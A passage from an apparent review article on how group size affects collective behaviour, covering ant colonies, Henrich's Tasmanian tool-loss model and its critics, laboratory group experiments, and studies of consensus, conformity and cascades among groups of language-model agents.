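Insects that share information differently do not show this threshold. *Resilience of bumblebee foraging behavior despite colony size reduction* found that colony size did not affect how bumblebees forage, and suggests this is because each bee learns for itself where the good flowers are. Even among ants that use trails, group behaviour can change gradually. Rockefeller University's *When ant colonies get bigger, new foraging behavior emerges* describes an experiment in which researchers enlarged colonies of clonal raider ants bit by bit. The ants' raids, which start when a scout finds prey and recruits others, gradually came to resemble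 the mass raids of army ants.

### Tasmania's lost tools

Skills can also fade if too few people learn them. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) used this idea to explain why Tasmania had so few kinds of tool. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, some 4,000 Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs and several kinds of net. Excavations at Rocky Cape in Tasmania suggest that some of the difference was due to loss. They yielded one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago.

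In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The most common result falls short of the original by an amount a. Copies also vary, by an amount b, and the best of many copies may beat the original. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N).

Skill therefore improves only if N is above e^(a/b − 0.577). A skill with a/b = 7 needs about 620 learners, one with a/b = 8 needs about 1,670, and one with a/b = 9 needs about 4,550. Henrich put the number of Tasmanian learners at 800 to 1,000, after accounting for the division of work between the sexes and leaving out children and older people. That would be enough to sustain a skill with a/b = 7 but not one with a/b = 8.

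In the model, each skill has its own threshold. A shrinking population would lose its hardest skills first and easier ones later, so there is no single critical population size for a whole toolkit. Each increase of 1 in a/b multiplies the number of learners required by 2.7.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and the history. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make and should have disappeared first if the theory were right.

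Their theoretical objection is that the threshold depends on whom people copy. Simulations in which learners copied the most common behaviour, or only their own parents, showed no link between population size and skill. Copying people at random produced a link only within a certain range of population sizes. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had already shown that if people copy the best person only some of the time, and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. However, his formula implies that no skill is lost on average when people learn from their parents, an optimistic assumption for a skill that is hard to copy.

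The wider evidence is mixed at best. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as how risky the environment was. Only two linked larger populations to more complex tools or culture, and neither controlled for specialisation, which tends to be greater in larger societies. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied in the same journal, and the dispute continues. Tasmania illustrates how a threshold could work, but it is weak evidence that one existed.

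### Group size in the laboratory

Derex, Beugin and colleagues varied group size directly in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013). According to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores, 366 male students played 15 rounds of a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players could make a simple arrowhead or a more complex fishing net, and could learn from one another's designs. The groups of 8 and 16 made the best tools.

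Larger groups were also less likely to lose the net altogether. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimates that a player alone would have had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the last round. If players chose independently, the chance that nobody in a group of N was still making nets would be 0.8^N.

| Group size | Groups making only arrowheads at the end | Expected from independent players |
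|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 64% |
| 4 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 41% |
| 8 | 2 of 12 (17%) | 17% |
| 16 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3% |

Assuming that players act independently explains the pattern well, and the resulting curve has no threshold. A large group is more likely to keep the net for the same reason that a large sample is more likely to include a rare item. Derex accepts that sample size may be the whole explanation, but argues that group size should affect culture mainly through sample size anyway. That is a fair defence of the original hypothesis, but it leaves little evidence that larger groups worked differently. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, concluded from the same data that large groups did worse than the results of smaller groups would predict. The 80% figure is also only an estimate, since nobody played alone.

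Other experiments give conflicting results on whether larger groups do better. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi) found that larger groups did better at jigsaw puzzles. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* summarises work by Muthukrishna and colleagues, who had people pass on skills such as tying complex knots. Learners who could watch five people improved much more over the generations than learners who could watch one. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) found that when people built paper planes, the smaller populations improved the most.

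*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) comes closer to showing a collective capability. Groups in the study made virtual artefacts more complex than any isolated person could make in the same time. But a group of ten puts in ten times as many hours of work in that time, so the comparison did not hold total work equal. Large groups did best when they were only partly connected, another sign that topology matters as well as size.

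### Cities and rope-pulling teams

Many effects of group size have no threshold. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, fitted the formula Y = Y₀N^β to data on cities, where N is population and Y is a total, such as wages or patents. When β is above 1, the total grows faster than the population. β was typically around 1.15 for measures of wealth and innovation, and 1.27 for new patents in the United States. At 1.15, a city with twice as many people produces 11% more per person. This difference is the same between cities of 50,000 and 100,000 people as between cities of five million and ten million, so the formula has no critical size.

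The exponents may not be universal. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2015) tried many ways of drawing city boundaries in England and Wales and found that most measures grew in proportion to population. Large cities also attract skilled people, which may explain some of their extra output.

Effort per person can also fall smoothly as a team grows. The French engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard men pulled on a rope, alone and together. *Ringelmann Rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) reports that each man pulled with 93% of his solo force in a pair, 56% in a team of seven, and 49% in a team of eight. The teams of seven and eight therefore both pulled about as hard as 3.9 men working alone.

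Some of the loss comes from poor timing and some from lower effort. In 1974, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues separated the two by having people pull a rope alone while believing that others were pulling behind them. They still pulled less hard. AI agents won't necessarily reduce their effort for the reasons people do, but they can get in one another's way, and coordination problems can also reduce the gain from adding more agents.

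### Dunbar's number

Studies of AI agents sometimes compare their results with Dunbar's number, a proposed limit of about 150 stable relationships per person. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar derived it in the early 1990s from data on other primates. Primate species with a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. He fitted a line to this relationship and extended it to humans, which gave a group size of 148, with a 95% confidence interval of about 100 to 231.

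Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the extrapolation from primate brains with newer data and methods that allow for how closely the species are related. One method gave averages between 69 and 109, with 95% intervals running from 4 to 520. Another gave averages between 16 and 42, with intervals from 2 to 336. They concluded that nobody can derive a cognitive limit on human groups this way. Dunbar defended his figure, partly by pointing to the sizes of real human communities and personal networks. Those may support a typical size near 150, but they do not justify the extrapolation.

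Even if the figure of 150 were well established, it would be a poor guide for AI agents. It describes how many relationships one person can maintain, and a group does not gain an ability when it reaches that size. An agent that can look up its past dealings with ten thousand others in a database also has a different kind of limit from a person's.

### Memory that fades and memory that lasts

In both ant trails and Henrich's model of lost skills, something useful decays, and only a large enough group renews it faster than it decays. AI agents can avoid this decay because a computer can copy a file exactly and keep it indefinitely. In Henrich's model, perfect copying makes both a and b zero, so a skill never deteriorates, even with one learner. But the skill also never improves through lucky mistakes, so any progress has to come from agents that deliberately try variations and keep the best.

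The threshold can return if the memory expires. Suppose a shared board deletes a note one day after its last renewal, and each agent renews it at random, about once every ten days. Ten agents would keep the note on the board for less than two days on average, fifty for about a month, and a hundred for about six years. If the board waited ten days before deleting, ten agents could keep a note for about sixty years. A developer can therefore remove this kind of critical size by changing the retention setting.

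Some kinds of decay are harder to prevent. Agents that run out of context often summarise what they know, and repeated summarising loses detail, much as human learners do. Even a perfectly preserved note becomes useless when the price, password or program it describes changes, so somebody has to keep checking it. Larger groups can do more of this checking, but a single agent with enough time could do it too.

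An ant trail grows stronger as more ants use it, but heavy traffic can work against a large group of agents that share a message board. On a board that shows only the latest 100 messages, each new message pushes out an old one. If 1,000 agents each post and read once an hour, a message stays visible for six minutes and reaches about 100 of them. With 10,000 agents, it stays visible for 36 seconds and still reaches about 100, so the share of the group that sees it falls from 10% to 1%.

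## Experiments on agreement among AI agents

Experiments on agreement are the most direct tests so far of how group size affects AI agents, and their results also depend on how much of the group each agent can see. Two of these experiments, published in journals in 2026, seem to contradict each other. In one, agents stopped reaching agreement once the group passed a certain size. In the other, groups past a certain size reached the same agreement every time.

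### A choice between two letters

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave groups of agents a choice between two options, with no right answer. Half the agents started with each option. A program then picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others under random names such as "X7v", each with its current option, and asked which option it wanted to support. The program updated the list after each answer and repeated the process. Nobody told the agents to follow the majority or to agree. They earned no reward and had no memory of earlier turns.

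The options were the letters k and z, because models choosing between "yes" and "no" strongly favoured "yes". A slight bias towards one letter remained, so the program kept swapping the two labels at random to cancel it.

The researchers ran each model 20 times in groups of 50 agents and let every agent update about ten times per run. Groups based on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed unanimously in every run, those based on Llama 3 70B did so in only some runs, and those based on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

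The researchers then measured how an agent's choice depends on the state of the group. Let m be the lead of one option, meaning the share of agents that hold it minus the share that hold the other. A 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. The chance that an agent chooses that option is approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures the pull of the majority. At β = 0 agents toss a coin, and at very high β they always join the larger side. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, each of which tends to line up with the average of the rest.

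Nine of the ten models followed this curve. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, went slightly against small majorities. The curve also depends on the prompt. Two of five wordings gave a very different curve for Llama 3 70B, and one did so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. β therefore describes a model together with a prompt, and a developer who rewords the prompt may have to measure it again.

### Why agreement needs β above 1

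Each time an agent updates, it drops its old option and picks a new one. If we count one option as +1 and the other as −1, the old option is worth m on average and the new one is worth 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). The lead therefore changes at the rate

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m,

with time measured so that each agent updates once per unit on average. The group settles where the two terms balance:

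m = tanh(βm).

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation. When one option has a small lead m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so the lead changes at the rate (β − 1)m. It shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1.

In a group split 60–40 with β = 0.9, the next agent chooses the leading option with a probability of 58.9%, slightly less than its current share, so the lead shrinks to zero. With β = 1.2, the probability is 61.8%, so the lead grows until m is about 0.66. The table shows how the outcome changes with β.

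| β | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Where the group settles | Group size with one dissenter on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 58.9% | 50–50 | – |
| 1.2 | 61.8% | 83–17 | 6 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 98–2 | 47 |
| 3 | 76.9% | 99.7–0.3 | about 390 |

The settled lead rises from zero without a jump as β passes 1, though steeply. It is already 0.17 at β = 1.01.

A lasting majority is easier to reach than unanimity. When β, the strength of the majority's pull, is 2, a group of 47 has one dissenter on average, so it will often be briefly unanimous. A group of 1,000 has about 21 dissenters and will almost never be unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues similarly derive that full agreement requires β to exceed about ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. So even if β stayed constant as a group grew, the group would eventually stop being unanimous, though it would still lean heavily to one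 side.

Agreement is always possible in a finite group, but it can be extremely unlikely. Fifty agents that choose by coin toss would all pick the same option about once in 560 trillion tries. The critical size in this experiment is therefore the size above which agreement takes too long to be worth waiting for.

### How large the groups could get

β usually fell as the group grew. Small groups therefore agreed quickly, and the time to agreement rose only slowly with size until the group came near its limit, where it shot up. This fits the definition of a critical size by Calvert and colleagues. Below the limit a group tends to settle in one of two states, agreement on k or agreement on z, and above it those two peaks give way to a single one near an even split.

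ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives the journal version's limits as around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, roughly 80 for GPT-4o, and about 1,000 or possibly more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest group tested, so its limit is unknown. An early version of the paper put the limits at about 50 for Llama 3 70B and about 150 for GPT-4o. These were the sizes at which β falls to 1, which the early version noted could only be an upper bound.

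According to the university's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (AlphaGalileo), an oversized group splits into two factions that each stick to their decision. Under the equation, however, every agent near an even split has about a 50% chance of choosing either option each time it updates, so the two camps stay roughly equal in size while their members keep changing sides.

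Models with better language skills agreed in larger groups. Across the ten models, β in groups of 50 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its correlation with the amount of text a model can process at once was weaker, at 0.49, and could be due to chance. The critical size rose roughly exponentially with scores on MMLU and five other tests. De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, which is why their title includes "human scale".

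The evidence for exponential growth is weak. The researchers could determine a critical size for only some of the ten models, and in the early version they fitted their curve without GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were far above it. In that version, they also based GPT-4 Turbo's time to agreement on five runs for most group sizes, three runs for 500 agents and a single run for 1,000. The evidence that models differ greatly in how large a group can agree is much stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

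A group that grows past this threshold loses agreement, which matters more for the question of new capabilities than the size at which it happens. In this experiment, adding agents never let a group do something that a smaller group could not.

### Whether the agents can read the list

The equation m = tanh(βm) does not include the number of agents. If β stayed at 2, a million agents would settle at the same 98–2 split as a thousand. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) therefore concludes that a group can lose its majority above some size only if β falls as the group grows. He argues that β falls because of a limit of perception. A model may struggle to notice a 60–40 majority in a list of a thousand lines, even though the proportion is the same as among ten agents.

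To test this, he gave the same prompt to six models, most of them newer. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted perfectly at every length, and the β of DeepSeek's chat model stayed near 1.9, so none of these three had a finite limit. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, β fell as the list grew. When he then added the totals to GPT-4o's prompt, so that it no longer had to count, its β stopped falling and its limit disappeared.

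Itkin puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900 agents, while De Marzo and colleagues found about 80. He questioned models about fixed lists instead of running live groups. This method overestimates β for small groups, so he doesn't claim to match their figures. If the formula holds, a group with "no finite limit" can keep a large majority at any size and still rarely be unanimous. For example, a β of 1.9 would leave 27 dissenters in a group of 1,000.

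De Marzo and colleagues had already tested whether their agents simply could not count, and the results suggest that they could. They showed the ten models strings of the letters k and z, with between 40% and 60% of each, and asked for the more common letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does not follow majorities at all, was right 80% of the time on strings of 501 letters, compared with 75% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 82.5% at 51 letters to 76% at 501. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on longer strings.

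One of Itkin's own checks also fits poorly with his explanation. When he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its β did not fall as the list got longer. GPT-4o can apparently read a long list when asked which opinion is more common. It seems not to do so when asked which opinion it supports, though it uses the totals if they are supplied. This would explain both sets of results better than an inability to perceive weak majorities, but it is an interpretation of a few tests on one model.

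Itkin reports another result that does not fit the tanh curve, which is that agents joined a 75–25 majority every time, however long the list was. With β near 1, the curve gives only a 73% chance of joining. If the result also holds above the critical size, a large group that starts evenly split would stay split, while one that starts with a strong majority would become unanimous. The outcome would then depend on the group's history, as it does for Pharaoh's ants in medium-sized colonies.

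On either explanation, this critical size comes from how the experimenters presented the information. Developers can help a large group agree by adding the totals to the prompt, but they can't rely on a long list to prevent agreement, because newer models can handle long lists.

### The naming game

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported that groups of tens of agents settled on shared words without a leader. The groups sometimes favoured one word even though individual agents had no preference. Flint and colleagues followed up in 2026 by studying how this depends on group size, letting each agent see only one partner at a time.

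A program picks two agents at random. Each chooses one of two words, such as "her" or "his", without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent then receives its partner's choice. An agent's memory holds its last five encounters, including both words and its score, but no information about the rest of the group.

To avoid triggering the models' safety training, the researchers asked them to predict what "Player 1" would choose rather than make their own choice. The models had to name the word before giving any reasons, so the results may not carry over to models that reason first.

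Running a language model for every move of a very large group would cost too much. But an agent that remembers five encounters between two words can be in only a limited number of states. Each encounter has four possible outcomes, since either player may have chosen either word, so the number of possible memories is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365.

The researchers gave a model each of these memories and recorded in a table the probability that it would choose each word. A simulated agent then only has to look up its current memory in the table and draw a word at random according to the listed probabilities. Groups that used the tables behaved very much like groups that ran the actual models.

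The researchers made tables for four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, which they call Qwen, and Llama 3.1 70B) and eleven pairs of words. Quadir's *More is different when AI agents work together, study suggests* says group sizes ranged from two to a million. Each run ended when at least 98% of recent encounters had produced a match, or after 1,000 rounds.

For infinitely large groups, the researchers replaced the simulation with a mean-field equation. If x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, then

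dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term counts agents that leave state k after another encounter, and the double sum counts agents that arrive in it. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that the first agent ends up in state k. Each of the 1,365 states has its own equation of this form. Because the equations average out chance, a given starting point always leads to the same result.

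The equation has two obvious resting points, where every memory contains only one word or only the other. Such a point is stable if the group returns to it after a few agents deviate. For most models and word pairs, one or both of these points were stable. Where both are stable, the group's starting state determines which one it reaches. All agents began with empty memories, and from that state the equation led to agreement on what the researchers call the "strong" word.

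### What changed with the size of the group

A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African", and larger groups did so more reliably. The right-hand column below shows a simple formula for comparison.

| Agents (N) | Runs that settled on "African" | Φ(0.2√N) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 63.5% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 73.6% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

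The formula approximates Condorcet's majority vote, in which the favoured word would win a share Φ(a√N) of the runs. Here Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and a is the strength of the lean. With a = 0.2, which corresponds to independent voters who each pick "African" about 60% of the time, Φ(a√N) comes close to the results for all but the smallest group. Like Condorcet's vote, the formula has no threshold in N.

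Flint and colleagues describe a threshold group size above which any group that reaches agreement always settles on the strong word. Under the polling formula, however, the weak word would still win about one run in 1,000 at 240 agents and one in 100,000 at 450, so the size at which the outcome starts to look certain depends partly on how many runs the researchers do. For this word pair at least, the change looks like a gradual crossover.

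The reported thresholds range from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". The polling formula may explain why they vary so much. A lean that is ten times weaker requires a group a hundred times larger to produce the same certainty, so modest differences between models or words can change the threshold substantially.

The size of the group also changed how it reached agreement. In a small group, whichever word gets ahead by luck in the first few encounters soon fills most memories, and the group settles within a few rounds. The first choices reflect what single agents prefer, so the result does too. In a large group, early luck averages out and neither word gets far ahead. Agents then choose with both words in their memories, and how they respond to that mix decides the outcome. Groups of intermediate size show some of both patterns,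 and some of their runs take very long to settle.

This explains the study's most striking result. A single Llama agent with an empty memory prefers "straight" to "gay". Groups of up to five did not reverse that preference, but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A tester who examined only one agent, or only a group of five, would have predicted the wrong word for groups of six or more. The polling formula cannot produce this reversal, because it assumes that the lean stays the same. The reversal also does not occur in the standard naming game, where Flint and colleagues gave each agent a fixed bias that does not depend on memory.

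The reversal at six is the best example so far of a group of AI agents whose behaviour changes direction with size. The simulation contains only the table of 1,365 probabilities, which the researchers obtained by questioning one model at a time, so the reversal does not come from anything that exists only in groups. A test of a single agent with an empty memory misses the reversal because it uses only one entry in the table.

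A few groups did not settle. Llama groups became less likely to agree on "old" or "young", and on "less" or "more", once they passed a certain size. The mean-field equation explains why. For "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, so a large group moves away from both and remains mixed. For "old" and "young", one agreement is unstable and the other is on the borderline between stable and unstable. Small groups can still reach agreement by chance. With "husband" and "wife", a few runs of small Qwen groups failed to settle, but large groups settled reliably.

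Flint and colleagues varied the points, the length of memory and the randomness of the models' answers, and the main patterns remained. They also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Larger groups were again more predictable, but cost limited the sizes the team could test, and they have not established whether reversals occur in this version.

Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, asks whether a group that converges on an answer has made an inference or held a lottery, in which one agent's arbitrary choice becomes the next agent's evidence until everyone agrees. He expects which one happens to depend partly on group size. The naming game fits that expectation, since groups of three settled on a word almost at random. But the large groups amplified a bias that every copy of the model shared, rather than reasoning towards a better answer. Their agreement on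 "African", even among a thousand agents, is therefore no more evidence for that word than the table of probabilities was.

### Why the two experiments disagree

In the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, each new member adds a line to the list that every agent reads, so group size changes the prompt and therefore how each agent behaves. In the naming game, an agent reads a record of its last five encounters regardless of group size. Adding members does not change how each agent behaves and only reduces the influence of chance.

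One equation can produce both results if the agents have a constant bias h towards one option, so that each chooses it with probability ½[tanh(βm + h) + 1]. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the favoured option 60% of the time. The group can still end up with about 96% of its members on the other option, but only if that option's share rises above roughly 60% at some point. If all agents begin with a coin toss, the disfavoured option starts above 60% in 17% of groups of ten, 6% of groups of fifty, and about three in a million groups of 500. Chance later in the run would change these figures, but larger groups would still end up on the favoured side more reliably, as they do in the naming game.

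β can fall as the group grows, as it did when agents had to read a longer list. Once β is low enough, the group can no longer hold a large majority for either option, and the favoured one keeps only a modest lead. When h = 0, as in the experiment with shuffled letters, that lead disappears too. Whether a larger group becomes more or less orderly thus depends on how adding a member affects the existing agents.

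The experiments differed in more than how much of the group each agent could see. Agents in the naming game had a memory and earned points for matching, while those choosing between k and z had no memory and earned no points. The labels in the k and z experiment were also shuffled, so neither letter could become the regular winner. The Llama groups that never settled on "old" or "young" show that large groups can fail to agree even when each agent sees only one partner.

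A cleaner comparison would change only the size of the group. For example, each agent could read a random sample of ten opinions, which would keep the prompt the same length at any group size. Later experiments on sparse networks, where each agent sees only a few others, come closer to this.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Both experiments measured behaviour without testing a collective capability. Choosing k over z achieves nothing. Agents in the naming game earned points, but two agents that always match earn as much per encounter as two members of a group of a thousand that has settled on a name. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), Giordano De Marzo describes majority-following as "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". Majority-following involves no division of labour and no reasoning about what others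 intend.

A tendency to agree could help a group of agents that needs a common standard, such as a file format, where any choice will do as long as everyone makes the same one. But when only one answer is correct, the same tendency can make agents less accurate. Dolan summarises a follow-up experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, who gave models simple visual tasks, such as deciding which of two lines matched a third in length. Alone, the models were always right. When the prompt included a group of other participants who had chosen the wrong line, the models began to choose it too, and did so more often if the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

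In another follow-up, the same team and two colleagues ran groups of 50 agents on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on subjects such as environmental policy and social justice. Groups often became stuck on a position that their members, asked individually, would have opposed. This can also happen in the equation with a constant lean, where a group can hold on to the disfavoured option once enough members have adopted it. The researchers also added a few agents that stubbornly supported the opposed position. These agents could win over the rest of the group, which kept the new position after the stubborn agents had gone.

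This is a tipping point with hysteresis, but it depends on the number of stubborn agents in a group of fixed size. Anyone looking for thresholds in deployed systems would therefore need to track how many agents push in one direction, as well as how many there are in total. Because of the hysteresis, removing the agents that caused a problem may not undo it.

Another limitation of the two main experiments is that every group consisted of copies of one model. This resembles a company running a thousand instances of the same product, but not a marketplace where agents from many companies meet. Results from the naming game suggest that the difference could be large. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences, but groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his". Flint and colleagues propose studying mixed groups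 next. A large group split evenly between models that lean towards different words might settle on the word favoured by the model with the stronger lean, or it might never settle.

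## Experiments that predict a group's behaviour from tests on one agent

Anyone with the table of single models' answers could have computed the naming game's reversal at six agents without running a live group. Four studies published between August and November 2026 examine how far this approach extends, and whether researchers can find a threshold before paying for a large group.

Researchers first put one agent in a controlled situation, such as showing it a claim and six messages about that claim, and ask it the same question many times. They repeat this for other situations until they have a response function, which gives the probability of each answer in every situation the agent might meet. They then put the response function into a model of the network and compute where the group should settle from each starting point. Finally, they run the full group and compare its behaviour with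 the prediction. De Marzo et al. and Flint et al. had already used much the same method, but with groups in which every agent could meet or see every other.

### How a stable outcome disappears

Many of the tipping points this method is used to find are folds, where a group with two stable outcomes loses one of them. An example comes from the equation that reconciled the two agreement experiments, with a majority force β of 2 and a constant bias h towards one option. While h is small, a group can settle on either option. The table shows what happens to the disfavoured option as h grows.

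| Bias (h) | Share of agents the disfavoured option can hold | Share it must start above to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 94% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 79% |
| 0.533 | 85% | 85% |
| above 0.533 | none | – |

The two shares meet at 85%, and beyond that point no starting split leads to a lasting majority for the disfavoured option. In a group that had such a majority, agents switch to the favoured option until about 99% have done so, so a tiny change in bias has a very large effect. Reducing the bias again does not restore the old majority, because the favoured option is still stable.

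Just past a fold, groups change slowly. If h is 0.55 and everyone starts on the disfavoured option, each agent must update about 25 times before the favoured option takes the lead. An experiment that stops after eight rounds would wrongly suggest that both outcomes were still stable.

Changing the group's size can also produce a fold. The model ant colonies have two stable states over a range of sizes, and there is a fold at each end of that range.

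### How many messages each agent reads

Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, looked for a fold as the number of messages each agent reads varies. In practice, context limits and cost restrict this number. Groups of 32 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, judged whether a statement about the climate was true. In each of eight rounds, every agent wrote a two-sentence message supporting its current view, read messages from some of the other agents, and judged the statement again.

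A program chose each agent's sources by going through the other agents in random order. It always accepted the first. Once an agent had r sources, the program accepted the next candidate with probability e^(−αr), so a larger α means fewer messages. In a group of N agents, each agent reads roughly ln(1 + α(N − 1))/α messages on average.

Fukushima measured the response function with 31,824 separate queries, each with a randomly composed set of messages. In its simplest form, the result was

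P(correct) = σ(0.73 + 0.42R − 0.57W),

where R and W are the numbers of messages for the right and wrong answers, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. The constant 0.73 plays the part of the bias h. An agent that reads nothing is right 67% of the time. After two messages for the wrong answer it is right 40% of the time, and after six only 6%.

Reading fewer messages could protect a group from error. These numbers imply that if everyone is wrong and each agent reads two messages, about 40% of the agents return to the right answer in the next round, and the wrong consensus breaks up. If each agent reads six, few change their answer and the wrong consensus may last. Fukushima's mean-field model put the fold at an average of 6.4 messages, below which a group should reach the right answer from any starting point. Agents actually gave each message less weight when they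 had more to read, but allowing for this only lowered the fold to 5.8.

In this model, each agent has more messages available in a larger group, so the fold implies a critical group size. With α = 1, an agent in a group of 32 reads about 3.7 messages on average. That average would reach 6.4 at around 460 agents, and a wrong consensus could last only in groups larger than that. Fukushima kept every group at 32 agents and did not test this.

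### Why the blind prediction failed

Fukushima recorded the prediction before running any groups, then ran 1,414 of them on four false statements. Among groups where at most eight of the 32 agents started with the right answer, the share that ended up wrong was predicted to drop below 20% near the fold. The actual share was 98% when agents read about ten messages and still 75% when they read fewer than four. When 24 agents started with the right answer, that answer won only 28% to 45% of the time.

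The main cause was the bias h. Fukushima had estimated it from 17 other statements, but for the four that the groups debated, it was only 0.16 to 0.55. With each statement's own bias and the same message weights, the model reproduces the observed pattern, and a wrong consensus is the only stable outcome for three of the four statements at every reading capacity tested. Fukushima made this correction after seeing the results, so it is a plausible explanation but not a successful forecast.

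The eight-round limit also made the test unfair near the fold. When Fukushima simulated the original rule for eight rounds, it met the 20% criterion only once the average number of messages agents read fell to about five. But the same simulation predicted almost no wrong consensus when agents read fewer than four messages, whereas 75% of the real groups in that range reached a wrong consensus. Slow change therefore cannot explain most of the failure.

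The bias depended on how a statement was worded, because Llama 3.1 8B tended to affirm whatever a statement asserted. When Fukushima rewrote the four false statements as denials, which made them true, groups affirmed those too and ended with 98% to 100% of agents correct. Testing only true statements would therefore have made the groups seem good at finding the truth. Llama 3.3 70B, which Fukushima tested only as a single agent, did not show this tendency.

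The method worked much better on Qwen3 8B. In 15 of 16 cases (eight new statements, each at two reading capacities), it correctly predicted whether one or both outcomes were stable. For the 11 cases where groups could go either way, it also predicted the tipping point, which is the share of agents that must start out right for the right side to win. These predictions were off by four percentage points on average. The results support the method at a fixed reading capacity. The fold remains a prediction, since no one has yet seen a group lose its wrong consensus as a result of its agents reading less.

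### Whether an agent's position matters

In Fukushima's networks, most agents read similar numbers of messages, but many real networks have hubs with far more links than the rest. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked whether a hub responds as other agents do. They placed 1,000 copies of Mistral 7B in each of three kinds of network. Two were random, with averages of two and five links per agent, and the third had hubs with up to 155 links. A few agents began by sharing a political post. Every other agent read how many of its contacts supported the post and decided whether to share it. It decided again each time that number rose.

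Agents with more contacts needed a larger number of them, but a smaller fraction, to share a post before they were likely to share it themselves. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18. This does not fit Watts's cascade model, which assumes that an agent switches at a fixed fraction of its contacts. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, an agent shared at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

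Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers, which took about two million queries per post. A mean-field calculation using these responses closely matched the full simulations, including the share of initial sharers at which a post began to spread widely. One post, and to a lesser extent a second, spread slightly earlier than predicted.

They then left the number of contacts out of the prediction and gave every agent the same average response to the fraction of its contacts that had shared a post. In the network with hubs, this changed the post's predicted reach by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. Using the average response also failed to predict a cascade in the sparsest network, where a post about gun rights spread from about 1.6% of agents to 73%. Agents with three contacts shared that post 82% of the time after one contact had, but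 the average response was 45%. Giving every agent the response measured in a single large group was usually at least as inaccurate as using the average response.

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the close match with the full response function is unsurprising. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements described them completely. The failed forecasts are more informative because they show that leaving out one relevant detail can ruin a forecast even for very simple agents.

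### Rules fitted inside groups

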